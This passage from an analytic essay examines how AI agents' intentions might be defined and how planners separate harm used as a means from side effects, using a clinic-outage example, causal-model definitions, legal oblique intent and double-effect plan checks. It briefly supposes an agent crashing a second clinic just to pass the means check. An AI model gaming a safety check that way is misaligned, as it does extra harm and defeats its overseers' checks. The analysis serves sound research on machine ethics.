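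The same choice arises for clinic B. If the agent's world model has separate variables for the first moments of the crash and the rest of the lost day, the agent intends only the first moments, since they are enough to trigger the failover. If the model has a single variable for "clinic B is down", the agent intends the whole outage. The definition turns the dispute between Bennett and Delaney over how finely to divide a harm into a question about the agent's model, which doesn't settle the dispute but gives an observer a model they can at least try to examine.

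The definition has a different problem when the agent also values a means for its own sake. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student whose good grades would lead to a job. The grades and the job are worth 10 points each and studying takes away 1, so studying scores 19. If she were going to get good grades anyway, not studying would score 20, so she intends the grades. If she were going to get the job anyway, not studying would score only 10. She would still study, so the definition implies that she does not intend to get the job. They fix this by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment, which separates the grades as a means from what she enjoys about them. The clinic example avoids the problem because the agent never values the crash for its own sake.

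### Bob's garage

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) first gives the example of Bob, who sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Bob would no longer want to start the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, but he would still want to if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car.

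A graph of the causal model shows part of this. Arrows run from Bob's decision to the payout and from the payout to his utility. Another arrow runs from his decision to the car, but none runs from the car to his utility. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an effect only if a chain of arrows leads from its decision to the effect and then to its utility, which rules out the car.

If a graph does contain such a chain, the agent intends the effect under some equations and probabilities, but not necessarily under its actual ones. This matters as soon as the agent cares about the harm. If Bob were sorry about the car, an arrow would run from the car to his utility, and the graph could no longer rule out that he intended the effect on it. Likewise, the graph distinguishes the two clinics only at a harm weight of 0. At a harm weight of 1, both outages affect the score, so we need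 the calculation to tell them apart.

Ward and colleagues correct a second definition in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's paper. The earlier inequality identifies which variables an agent intends to affect, but not which result it intends. A surgeon who attempts a risky operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but a definition shouldn't imply that she intended the patient's death if the operation fails. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore required an intended result to be the best that the agent thinks possible.

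Ward and colleagues found a case where the earlier definition goes wrong. A recommendation algorithm chooses videos to maximize watching time, and its best result comes when the user falls asleep with the app running, which the algorithm cannot influence. That definition implies that the algorithm intends the user to "watch" only when the user is asleep. Ward and colleagues instead hold the result fixed only in the circumstances where the agent's choice is supposed to bring it about. An agent that intends an outcome under their definition must have caused it, at least according to the agent's own model of the world.

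### Inferring intention from behaviour

So far we have assumed that we know the agent's scores and beliefs. With a real AI system we often know neither. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version of their definition, in which the agent intended an effect if it changes what it does when we arrange for the effect to happen anyway.

They prove that the two versions agree if the agent is *robustly optimal*, meaning that it would choose the best option available both in the actual situation and after any change to it. Suppose the agent chose M, and we arrange for clinic B's system to crash anyway. M's score does not change, because M would have caused the crash itself. If a robustly optimal agent now switches to doing nothing, doing nothing must score at least as well as M, which is what the belief-based definition requires. Conversely, if doing nothing now scores higher than M,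 a robustly optimal agent will switch. If the two tie, it might stay with M, so the theorem also assumes that the agent prefers one option to another only when the first scores strictly higher.

An outcome ranker that breaks ties by coin toss violates that last assumption. Suppose it has a harm weight of 0 and has chosen S, and we arrange for clinic A's system to go down anyway. S and M still score 9.7 each. If the ranker tosses the coin again and switches to M, an observer would wrongly conclude that it had intended clinic A's outage. At a harm weight of 1 this mistake cannot happen, because M would now leave two clinics without their systems and score only 7.7. An observer could also prevent the mistake by removing M from the options before running the test.

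The test can also miss an intention if the agent does not adapt. An agent that carries out a stored plan M without checking the system will send the crash command even if the system has already crashed. Its behaviour does not change, so by the behavioural definition it did not intend the crash, although its plan relied on the crash.

Ward and colleagues applied the test to agents trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin in front of this agent, it kept running to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not enough to explain its behavior. Another agent, which had trained with coins in many places, changed course when the coin moved, which suggests it intended to get the coin.

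They also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew an aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, it advised him to take the aspirin if he was not allergic. This change fits an intention to get the user medical attention, since telling him to call was no longer necessary once help was coming.

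Another result is harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user named the explosive and said he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him how. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the new wording led it to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. In either case, the change to the prompt did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make the explosive. These demonstrations use a few prompts on an old model, and they show both how to use the method and how it can mislead. Researchers still rely on the definition. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses it to exclude accidental misleading from what counts as deception.

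### Intention without planning

The same test works on a bounded planner. If clinic B's system is going to crash anyway, a planner looking for a short way to get the service running doesn't need to do anything. If clinic A's system is going to crash anyway, the planner still needs a plan, and it takes S again if S comes first in its search. For both clinics, the test gives the same answers for the planner as for the ranker, even though only the ranker compared complete outcomes.

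An agent may not need to plan in order to act with intention. In *model-free* reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take, without building a model of their effects. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) applies a definition taken from Duff, on which a person acts with intention when they want a result, believe that an act might bring it about and act because of that belief. The definition doesn't mention planning. An agent rewarded for a result could be said to want it, and training makes the actions that lead to it more likely. The paper concedes that calling this learned tendency a belief may be a stretch.

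That concession matters because both causal definitions depend on what the agent believes causes what. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, notes that a model-free algorithm might not explicitly predict the results of its actions. Such an agent could learn to crash clinic B because crashing it had always been rewarded, and might keep doing so even when the server was already free. How an agent reaches its decisions therefore affects how well the behavioural test works on it. But the definition of a means does not require any search, narrow or otherwise.

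### A penalty for harm used as a means

We can work out which harm an outcome ranker intends, but the ranker never makes that calculation. It compares S and M unmodified, gives them the same score and picks one at random.

To make the difference count, we could subtract 5 points from any plan that uses harm as a means:

| Plan | Score at harm weight 0 | Score at harm weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| S (outage at clinic A is a side effect) | 9.7 | 8.7 |
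| M (crash at clinic B is a means) | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| W (new machine) | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| N (nothing) | 0 | 0 |

The ranker now places S above M at either harm weight. If M and N were the only options left, it would still choose M. The penalty discourages using harm as a means but does not forbid it. At a harm weight of 0, the penalty would have to exceed 9.7 points for the agent to prefer doing nothing. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) describes a planner that uses penalties similarly. Experts in the field and in ethics assign a penalty to each policy breach, for example from 1 to 3 points, and the planner considers these penalties along with how long a plan takes.

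The test could be circular, because it uses the agent's scores to find out which harms are means, and the penalty changes those scores. We can avoid this by running the test on the original scores and subtracting the penalty afterwards.

It is harder to say whether the new score is still a utility function. S and M harm different clinics, so their scores could differ simply because harm to one clinic counts for more. But suppose both plans took down clinic B, S by cutting off its power and M by crashing it. By the evening, the situation would be the same under either plan, with the service running and clinic B having lost a day. The original score would be the same too, but with the penalty M would score 5 points less than S because of how it caused the outage.

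The new score counts as a utility function if utility can depend on everything that happens along the way, but not if it can depend only on the final state of the world, because the score gives two different numbers to the same final state. Under the broader definition, each course of events gets one number, and the agent still chooses the plan with the highest. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's utility functions already fit this definition, because they assign numbers to complete sets of values, including those of intermediate events such as the failover.

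Measures of harm can also depend on more than the final state. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) contrasts two accounts that do. Under the first, a decision harms someone if it causes harm, and under the second, it harms her if she would have been better off without it.

The broader reading seems reasonable, since people care about how outcomes happen. A runner who wins a race because the leader fell may value the medal less than one she won outright. On this reading, an agent can rank every available outcome and still treat means differently from side effects, if it values the difference. The ranker was indifferent between S and M because of the score we gave it.

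### What a utility description leaves out

The problem with the broader reading is that almost any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For any agent, we can list what it does in every situation, then give 1 point to each action on the list and 0 to every other action. The agent maximizes this utility function because we wrote the function to fit it. The same method works for a thermostat, and for a bounded planner that chose M only because it found M first.

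*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) makes the same point about causal models. If we allow any utility function, we can treat whatever determines a variable's behaviour as an agent. Even a constant utility function is enough, because every choice maximizes it.

An agent that can be described as maximizing utility may have compared complete outcomes, searched for one way to reach a goal or acted from habit. The argument that outcome rankers have no use for the line between means and side effects applies to agents that actually choose by comparing scores of a certain kind, but not to every agent whose behaviour fits a utility function.

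Where the line falls also depends on which utility function we use to describe the agent. Suppose we explain its choice of M with a function that gives 1 point for choosing M and 0 for anything else. If clinic B's system were going to crash anyway, the agent would still choose M, since doing nothing would score 0, so it does not intend the crash. It doesn't intend to run the service either. Under the original scores, the agent makes the same choice but intends both.

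We therefore need evidence about the utility function beyond the choice we are trying to explain, and we can get it by changing the situation. If clinic B's system has already crashed, an agent that wants the service running will leave it alone, while an agent that gets a point for choosing M will carry out the plan regardless. Someone could defend the second description by adding a new entry to the list for each test, but a list of everything an agent does predicts nothing about situations not yet listed. A short function, such as 10 points for a running service minus 0.1 for each step, makes predictions about new situations that we can check.

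Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that agents do not come with complete probabilities and utilities, and that working them out takes effort. We can use their definition to determine what an agent intends once we have a well-supported account of what it values and believes. Getting that account is often the hard part for current AI systems.

### Side effects that the agent is sure of

Criminal law offers a different place to draw the line. Ashton's companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), uses a standard legal example in which a man puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance, knowing that the explosion will kill everyone on board. Ashton assigns him 100 points for the payout, 1 point for going shopping instead and a negative number, *k*, for the deaths. If the passengers were going to die anyway, shopping would score 1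 + *k* and the bomb 100 + *k*, so he would still choose the bomb. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition therefore implies that he does not intend the deaths, however much he minds them.

In England and Wales, a jury may find that a defendant intended a death, even if it was only a side effect of his plan, if the death was virtually certain and he knew this. Lawyers call this *oblique intent*, and it can be enough for murder. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have adopted in whole or in part, has a similar category for people who act knowing that a result is "practically certain".

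Ashton turns this into a definition with a probability threshold. An agent obliquely intends a side effect if the effect's probability is above the threshold, either given what the agent does or once we also assume that the agent gets the result it wants. The second condition covers a bomb with only a 1.5 percent chance of going off. The passengers will probably survive, but they will almost certainly die if the bomber's plan works.

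By this definition, the agent that chooses S obliquely intends clinic A's outage, because it knows the outage will follow. The agent that chooses M directly intends clinic B's crash. The law could then hold both agents responsible for intended harm, and the important line would be between harms an agent is almost sure of and harms it thinks unlikely. If switching the power caused clinic A's outage only one time in ten, the agent would not even obliquely intend it. A court could still call the agent reckless if it knowingly took a serious and unjustified risk. This use of "reckless" is narrower than Anthropic's.

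The law still distinguishes means from side effects. A side effect counts as intended only if it is nearly certain, whereas a means counts as intended even when success is unlikely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill his target. A means also counts as intended when the motive is good. An English court found that a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption had intended to corrupt a public official.

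An observer can apply Ashton's definition of oblique intent without knowing the agent's utility function. The observer only needs to know what the agent predicted and that it intended something else. Ashton also expects algorithms to do more harm by pursuing a goal carelessly than by aiming at harm, which would make side effects a more urgent problem than intended harm.

Ashton's definition of direct intent is less convincing. One clause treats a foreseeable result as aimed at if another available action would have been less likely to cause it. Since the bomber could have gone shopping, this clause makes the deaths directly intended after all, and it would do the same for clinic A's outage. It would even cover unlikely side effects, such as a road accident on the way to work, if the agent could have stayed at home. Without the clause, the definition distinguishes direct from oblique intent.

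A rule that simply forbids obliquely intended harm doesn't work either. A surgeon may be certain that an operation will injure the patient, and Ashton uses double effect and the legal defence of necessity to explain why the surgeon is not to blame. Double effect might likewise excuse S when W is unavailable.

An outcome ranker applies neither the law's threshold nor the line between means and side effects unless someone writes it into the score. At a harm weight of 1, it deducts 0.1 points for a one-in-ten chance of an outage and 1 point for a certain one. The deduction rises in proportion to the probability, with no jump at the threshold.

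## Planning algorithms: which effects a search keeps track of

The definitions based on causal models identify a means without reference to how the agent found its plan. Some planning programs, though, seem to identify the means while they search. They start from the goal, list the conditions it requires, then list what those conditions require, and continue until they reach conditions that already hold. These lists would include clinic B's crash but not clinic A's outage. This is the strongest argument that the line between means and side effects comes from search.

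### Facts, actions and goals

*Classical planning* deals with problems in which an agent knows the current state of the world and what each of its actions will do. The usual notation is named after STRIPS, a program that searched for a sequence of actions leading to a state in which it could prove that the goal was true (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971).

Hoffmann and Nebel (2001), in *The FF Planning System*, define a state as a list of facts. An action has preconditions, which are the facts that must be in the state before the agent can take it. It also has a list of facts it adds to the state and a list of facts it deletes. The goal is a partial list of facts, and a plan succeeds if the final state contains all of them, whatever else it contains.

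Leaving the other facts unspecified can be dangerous. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) repeats an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot sent to fetch coffee might treat killing everyone in the queue as acceptable because its goal mentions only the coffee.

The basic form of this notation has no automatic events, so in the clinic example the failover and the start of the service on the spare server count as actions. They are the second and third steps of plan M.

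| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch power | control of the switch | machine powered, clinic A off | clinic A on |
| Boot machine | machine powered | machine ready | |
| Start service on machine | machine ready | service running | |
| Crash clinic B | access to clinic B | clinic B crashed | clinic B on |
| Failover | clinic B crashed | server free | |
| Start service on server | server free | service running | |

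The top three actions in the table make up plan S, and the bottom three make up plan M. The table leaves out the nine actions of plan W, which harms nobody. At the start, both clinics are on, and the agent controls the switch and has access to clinic B. The only fact in the goal is "service running".

### Searching backward from the goal

A *backward search* begins with the goal and asks which action could come last. Bonet and Geffner (2001), in *Planning as heuristic search*, give the rule. The action must add at least one fact on the current list and delete none of them. To get the new list, the planner removes the facts that the action adds and puts in the action's preconditions:

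new list = (old list − facts added) + preconditions

The search stops when every fact on the list is true in the starting state. Each fact the planner still has to bring about is a subgoal.

For plan M, the planner starts with "service running" and chooses "start service on server" as the last action. That action adds "service running", so the planner replaces this fact in its list with the action's precondition, "server free". The failover would free the server, so the planner replaces "server free" with "clinic B crashed". The agent can crash clinic B because it has access to the clinic's system. The planner then reverses the order of the actions to get its plan.

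| Point in the plan | List for M | List for S |
|---|---|---|
| After the last action | service running | service running |
| Before the last action | server free | machine ready |
| Before the second action | clinic B crashed | machine powered |
| Before the first action | access to clinic B | control of the switch |

"Clinic B crashed" is a subgoal in M. Switching the power adds "clinic A off", but that fact appears nowhere in the column for S. The planner chose the action because it also adds "machine powered". "Clinic A off" was not on the list, so there was nothing to remove.

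The planner therefore has to work out how to crash clinic B, but never how to cut off clinic A. This was one of Bratman's marks of intention, and a simple program has it here without any theory of intention. However, a backward search may set the crash as a subgoal while exploring M, then abandon M and return S. To find the means in the returned plan, we have to look only at the lists that led to that plan.

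As with causal models, the result depends on how the world model divides up events. If the failover depended only on the first moments of the crash, the search would not keep track of the rest of the lost day, just as it does not keep track of clinic A's outage.

Some planners keep a more explicit record. *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2024) describes *plan-space planning*, in which the program builds an incomplete plan and repairs its faults. Whenever one action supplies a fact that another needs, the planner stores a *causal link* between them. Plan M would have a link from the crash to the failover, labelled "clinic B crashed", but plan S would have no link labelled "clinic A off".

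Causal links also limit which other actions the planner can add. Suppose the agent had another reason to restart clinic B's system that day. A restart between the crash and the failover would undo the condition the failover needs, so the planner would have to put it before the crash or after the failover. Causal links therefore keep out conflicting actions, as intentions do on Bratman's account.

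### When an extra effect gets in the way

A backward search does take account of an extra effect if it would undo something the plan needs. *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents* gives an example in its section *Regression Planning*, where the goals are for Sam to no longer want coffee and for the robot to be holding coffee. Delivering coffee would satisfy Sam but leave the robot without any, so the delivery cannot be the last action. The robot has to deliver one coffee and then pick up another.

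The same check could protect clinic A. If the goal were "service running" and "clinic A on", the planner could work back through S as before, carrying "clinic A on" from list to list. When it reached "switch power", it would reject the action because it deletes a fact on the list. That fact would be there because the goal required it, whether or not the planner gave any weight to the harm. If the goal instead required an old printer to stay on, the same check would protect the printer and not the clinic.

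This protection is also weaker than it looks, because the goal describes only the plan's final state. In an example from Ghallab and colleagues, a robot starts at dock 3 and must finish there holding a container that is initially at dock 1. The robot is already in the right place, but the plan sends it to dock 1 to get the container and then back. Similarly, if the agent could connect clinic A to a generator, it could cut off the clinic, start the service and then connect the generator. The service and the clinic would both be running at the end, but the clinic would have been without its system in the meantime.

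### Searching forward from the start

A *forward search* starts from the current state, applies an action whose preconditions hold, and works out the complete state that would follow. In Ghallab and colleagues' general procedure, the planner keeps a set of partial plans and the state each one leads to. It picks a partial plan and checks whether its state satisfies the goal. If not, it makes a separate extension of the plan for each action available in that state.

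Switching the power produces a state that contains "machine powered", "clinic A off" and "clinic B on". Booting the machine adds "machine ready", and starting the service adds "service running". The planner calculates clinic A's outage at the first step and copies it into every later state. Its goal test checks only for "service running", which is present in the final state, so the planner returns S.

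While building M, the planner reaches a state with "clinic A on" and "clinic B crashed", then adds "server free" and finally "service running". The final state of M includes the crash, just as the final state of S includes clinic A's outage. Neither fact is part of the goal, and the planner set neither as a subgoal.

S and M tie at three steps. Ghallab and colleagues mention breaking ties by taking the leftmost plan in the search tree. The order in which somebody wrote down the actions could then determine the choice of clinic.

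The forward search does not record which effects are means, but we can recover this from the preconditions of the actions in the plan. The failover in M requires "clinic B crashed", while no action in S requires "clinic A off". A backward planner and a forward planner could both return M, with the same three actions in the same order. Only the backward planner would have had the crash as a subgoal, but M needs the crash whichever planner found it.

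Engineers usually choose the search direction for speed. Bonet and Geffner compared a backward planner, HSPr, with a forward planner, HSP2. On a set of delivery problems, HSPr took about a quarter of the time HSP2 did. On the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, HSP2 solved all six versions tested and HSPr solved only the three smallest. HSPr did worse on puzzles of this kind partly because a backward search can pursue conditions that can't all be true at once, such as two blocks each resting directly on the same small block. According to course slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, most current systems search forward because it is easier to design good estimates for forward search. It would be odd if a choice made for these reasons determined whether an agent used clinic B as a means.

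### Estimates that ignore losses

A forward search must choose which states to explore first. Most planners use a *heuristic*, a quick estimate of how far a state is from the goal. Both HSP2 and FF (Hoffmann and Nebel's planner) compute their estimates by assuming that actions never delete facts. Any condition that becomes true then stays true, which makes the problem much easier.

In Ghallab and colleagues' example, the robot moves from dock 3 to dock 1 and picks up the container. In the simplified version, it is then at dock 1 and still at dock 3, so it appears to have finished in two actions, when it needs a third to return to dock 3. The estimate is too low, but it can still help the planner compare states.

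The same simplification hides losses. After the agent switches the power, the simplified state contains both "clinic A on" and "clinic A off". If the goal required clinic A to stay on, the estimate would still treat S as a three-step solution. The search itself would detect that "clinic A on" was missing, because it computes real states with the deletions included. But the heuristic affects where the planner looks, and it ignores losses, which include many harms.

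FF's heuristic can also exclude a harmless plan from the search. FF solves the simplified problem from the current state and gives priority to actions that help to start that solution, which Hoffmann and Nebel call *helpful actions*. In the clinic example, the simplified solution would follow the three-step route of S or M. W's first action would not count as helpful, so FF would normally set it aside. FF runs a more thorough search if its quick search fails, but here the quick search would succeed with a plan that harms a clinic.

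Forward planners use some backward reasoning to make their estimates. FF extracts its simplified solution by starting from the goal and collecting the preconditions of the actions it selects. Ghallab and colleagues also describe heuristics based on *landmarks*, which are conditions that every solution must make true at some point. If S were the only plan that could start the service, "clinic A off" would be a landmark, because every solution would cut off clinic A. But their algorithm for finding landmarks works back from the goal through preconditions, so it would find "machine ready" and "machine powered" but not "clinic A off". A procedure that follows what the goal needs can therefore miss a side effect even when it is unavoidable.

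### Missing, predicted or scored

A planner can fail to avoid clinic A's outage for different reasons, and we need to keep three cases apart.

The outage may be missing from the world model. If the model's entry for "switch power" lists only "machine powered", no search in either direction can find the outage, however many plans it examines. Klassen and colleagues warn that the symbols a programmer chooses for one problem may be unable to represent a side effect. For example, if a delivery robot's model has no symbol for the state of a vase, it cannot predict that the robot will break the vase.

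The planner may instead predict the outage but not score it. In the forward search above, the state includes "clinic A off", but this does not affect the choice of plan. More accurate predictions would not change the plan, because the planner already predicts the outage correctly.

Finally, the planner may predict the outage and score it. With the earlier penalties of 0.1 for a step and 1 for an outage, S and M each total 1.3 and W totals 0.9. Ghallab and colleagues describe *uniform-cost search*, which always extends the partial plan with the lowest total penalty and is guaranteed to find the complete plan with the lowest total. It would return W, as would an outcome ranker with a harm weight of 1. The two still differ when every route to the goal does too much harm. If W were unavailable and the penalty for an outage were 20, the ranker would do nothing, but the planner would still harm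 a clinic because doing nothing does not reach the goal.

Scoring the harm does not guarantee that a faster search will avoid it. *Greedy best-first search*, which Ghallab and colleagues call the most frequently used method when a plan need not be the best one, chooses where to go next using only the estimated remaining cost. That cost is 0.2 after S's first step and 0.8 after W's, so the search continues with S. The outage does not affect this choice because the search has already counted it as a past cost.

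The A\* method adds the past cost to the estimate. It gets 1.1 + 0.2 = 1.3 for S and 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 for W, so it continues with W. HSP2 also adds the two, but it multiplies the estimate by 5 to reach a goal sooner. With that weight, S gets 1.1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2.1 and W gets 0.1 + 5 × 0.8 = 4.1, so the search goes back to S, or to M, which has the same numbers. These figures assume perfect estimates. The planner predicts the harm and scores it correctly, but still chooses it because the weight favors reaching a goal sooner.

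A planner built on a language model can combine these cases in one search. In one design, the model proposes several next steps and rates the state each would lead to, and an ordinary search program uses the ratings in place of a heuristic to decide which to extend. If the model is prompted to rate only how close each state is to the goal, it might mention clinic A's outage in its description but give it no weight. If it is also prompted to consider damage, the outage can lower the rating. Because the model writes a new description of each state, it could include the outage on one run and omit it on another.

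### Is an unforeseen harm a side effect or an accident?

The case for backward search has so far relied on clinic A's outage never appearing in its lists. A critic could answer that this is the wrong distinction, because the doctrine of double effect compares harms that the agent foresees, as the strategic bomber foresees the children's deaths. An agent whose world model has no connection between the power switch and clinic A does not foresee the outage, so it is more like a driver whose brakes fail without warning. Its search has separated means from accidents, and the moral question about an accident is usually whether the agent should have foreseen it.

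The objection also applies to some planners with complete world models. A backward planner's model may include the outage as one of the facts that "switch power" adds, but the planner may still never work out the final state of S. It then fails to foresee the outage even though it has the information to do so.

A planner could meet the objection by searching in both directions. It could find S by backward search and then run the plan forward to predict its other effects. It would then foresee clinic A's outage, which was never a subgoal. If it did the same with M, it would foresee clinic B's crash, which was a subgoal. This planner's search method therefore separates foreseen means from foreseen side effects.

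But the difference between the two harms was there without the backward search. In all three cases above, S does not rely on clinic A's outage:

- If the outage is missing from the model, the switch still powers the machine, and the outage adds nothing.
- If the planner predicts the outage without scoring it, the outage is in every later state, but no later action has it as a precondition.
- If the planner scores the outage, S becomes less attractive, but its actions still have the same preconditions.

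M relies on clinic B's crash whether the planner ignores the harm or subtracts a point for it. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel define an effect as a means if removing it from one or more actions in a finished plan makes part of the goal fail when the plan is run again. This definition doesn't refer to search, so the result is the same whether a backward search, a forward search or a person wrote the plan.

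A means can also be unforeseen. Suppose the agent's world model contains a command that "frees a server", but nobody has recorded that the command works by crashing clinic B. When the agent sends the command, the service depends on the crash, but the agent did not plan the crash, and it seems fair to call it an accident. Whether a plan relies on a harm is therefore a separate question from whether the agent foresees it, and double effect applies the distinction between means and side effects only to foreseen harms.

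The accident objection shows that a backward search is not enough to draw the line between means and side effects that double effect requires. The reply keeps the line but defines it by what the plan relies on. A backward search contributes by recording this dependence while the agent is still choosing.

### A harmful subgoal does not deter the planner

Having to aim at clinic B's crash does not make the planner any less likely to cause it. When "clinic B crashed" comes up on the list, the planner looks for an action that adds it, just as it did for "server free". If anything, the search does more to bring about the crash than to bring about clinic A's outage, because the planner is looking for ways to cause the crash.

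The planner will avoid the subgoal only if somebody adds a rule that checks for it. The rule could check each new list for facts marked as harmful and reject any plan whose list contains one. It would reject M when "clinic B crashed" appeared on a list, but it would allow S because "clinic A off" is never on one. The planner would then reject harm as a means and allow it as a side effect, even though it gave no weight to harm anywhere else.

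A rule about states would treat the two plans alike. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studies planning problems in which a given condition must remain false throughout the plan. If the condition were "clinic A off or clinic B crashed", both S and M would break the rule, and a planner that could look nine steps ahead would have to use W. The paper's methods learn during the search which states are bound to lead to the forbidden condition, so the planner can turn back early. The rule about states would also stop the agent from cutting off clinic A and reconnecting it before the end. It protects the clinics better than the rule about subgoals does, but it does not distinguish means from side effects.

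The rule about subgoals also covers much less than the full doctrine of double effect, because it would accept S even if W was available or the service was trivial. Its results depend on which facts the world model includes. If the failover's precondition were "clinic B's signal lost" and only the lost day were marked harmful, M would pass. The rule also works only on a planner that keeps subgoals. A forward planner can reach M without listing the crash as a subgoal, so a rule against harmful means would have to examine the plan's preconditions afterwards.

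## Checking a finished plan for harm used as a means, and what the check costs

A forward search can return plan M without listing clinic B's crash as a subgoal, so we have to check the finished plan to catch harm used as a means. The check needs the plan's steps, the goal and a world model.

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, by Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord, sketches such a check for classical planners. One effect is a means to another if some action in the plan has the first as a precondition and a later action adds the second. This definition gives the right answers for plans M and S.

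Lindner and colleagues found a simple plan for which the rule gives the wrong answer. A robot announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice want some, then serves Bob, followed by Alice. Bob's wish for tea is a precondition of serving Bob, and a later action gives Alice her tea, so the rule counts Bob's wish as a means to Alice's tea. But Alice would get her tea even if Bob wanted none. We cannot tell from the order of the steps whether a later step depends on an earlier effect.

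### The effect-deletion test

Lindner and colleagues replaced the rule with their own definition of a means, which we can call the *effect-deletion test*. An effect is a means if part of the goal fails when we delete the effect from the finished plan and rerun the plan, skipping any action whose preconditions no longer hold. If we delete Bob's wish for tea, the robot doesn't serve Bob but still serves Alice, so his wish was a means to his own tea but not to hers.

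If we delete "clinic A off" from plan S, every later action still goes ahead, so the outage is a side effect. If we delete "clinic B crashed" from plan M, we have to skip the failover and then the start of the service, so the crash is a means.

Lindner and colleagues ran the test on two trolley cases. In the first, a bystander pulls a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it kills one man. If we delete his death, the trolley is still on the other track and the five still live, so his death is a side effect. In the second, the bystander pushes a big man off a footbridge, and his body stops the trolley. The model uses a single fact to represent the man being dead on the track. If we delete that fact, he stays on the bridge and the trolley kills the five, so his death is a means.

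They then define a rule against *instrumental harm*, or harm used as a means. A plan breaks the rule if any harmful fact in its final state was a means to part of the goal. The rule is one of five conditions in their version of double effect. The table assumes that a running service is worth 10 points and an outage −1, and that no action in S or M is bad in itself. In the trolley cases, each survivor counts for 1 point and each death for −1.

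| Condition | Pull the lever | Push the man | Plan S | Plan M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action is bad in itself | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Some part of the goal is good | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| No part of the goal is bad | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| No harm is a means to the goal | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| The final state has a positive total | pass (4) | pass (4) | pass (9) | pass (9) |

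Pushing the man fails twice because Lindner and colleagues rated the push itself as bad, whereas M fails only because it uses the crash as a means.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord got the same trolley verdicts from a program that reasons in formal logic, with two people on the main track instead of five. Their two cases also differed only in the condition about means. The program checked that condition in less than half a second in each case. They also wanted to require that the agent would rather not have had to act at all, but left this for later work because it was hard to formalize.

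The five conditions are looser than the traditional doctrine because they don't require the agent to look for a less harmful plan, so S passes even when the harmless plan W is available. The conditions are also stricter in one way, because the last one adds up everything in the final state, including harm the agent had no part in. A rescuer who saves three people out of ten would fail it, since three survivors and seven deaths come to −4.

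The rule against instrumental harm also misses harm that is undone before the plan ends. If the agent repaired clinic B's system after starting the service, "clinic B crashed" would be false in the final state and M would pass. To catch temporary harm, Lindner and colleagues suggest adding a fact that becomes true when the harm happens and stays true. That works for a rule against causing any harm, but not for this rule, because deleting the new fact, "clinic B has been down", would not affect the failover, which depends on the crash itself. The test would therefore count the recorded harm as a side effect. A better fix would be to apply the rule to every harmful fact that was true at any point in the plan.

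### Why the test has to try combinations

Deleting one effect at a time can miss a means. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a plan that switches on a lamp and lights a candle so that an object in the room is visible. Both actions light the room. If we delete that effect from only one of them, the other still lights the room and the object stays visible. The object is no longer visible only when we delete the effect from both.

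Deleting every occurrence of an effect at once can also miss a means. Suppose a light is off, the goal is for it to be off at the end, and the plan presses a toggle switch twice. If we delete both presses, the light stays off and the goal is still met, but if we delete only one, the light ends up on and the goal fails. The test therefore has to try deleting the effect at every combination of the places where it occurs. The effect counts as a means if at least one combination makes part of the goal fail.

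This matters for harmful plans too. If the agent sent two crash commands to clinic B and either would have worked, deleting one at a time would make the crash look like a side effect.

But the test combines only occurrences of the same effect. Suppose a crash at either clinic B or clinic C would trigger the failover, and the agent crashes both. If we delete either crash, the other still frees the server, so neither counts as a means. The plan passes all five conditions with a total of 8, although it does twice as much harm as M. An agent searching for plans that pass the check could find this one and crash the second clinic just to pass.

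Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022) argue in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* that most earlier attempts to formalize ethical rules for machines could not deal with such cases. In one example, two factories discharge wastewater into a lake at the same time, and either discharge alone would leave a village without drinking water. Removing one factory would not prevent the harm, yet it seems wrong to say that neither caused it. They instead count something as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that would be enough for the result. Each factory meets this test, and so would each crash. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition would also catch the crashes, because if either clinic were going to crash anyway, the agent could get its server by doing nothing.

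### What the check costs

Each additional occurrence of an effect doubles the number of combinations. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates this kind of growth with a salad bar. Thirty ingredients allow more than a billion salads, and imagining them all at one per second would take about 34 years.

Computer scientists classify problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with their size. A method runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Lindner and colleagues classified several ethical checks in this way.

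The easiest check is whether any action in a plan is bad in itself. We go through the plan once and look up each action's rating, so the work grows in proportion to the plan's length.

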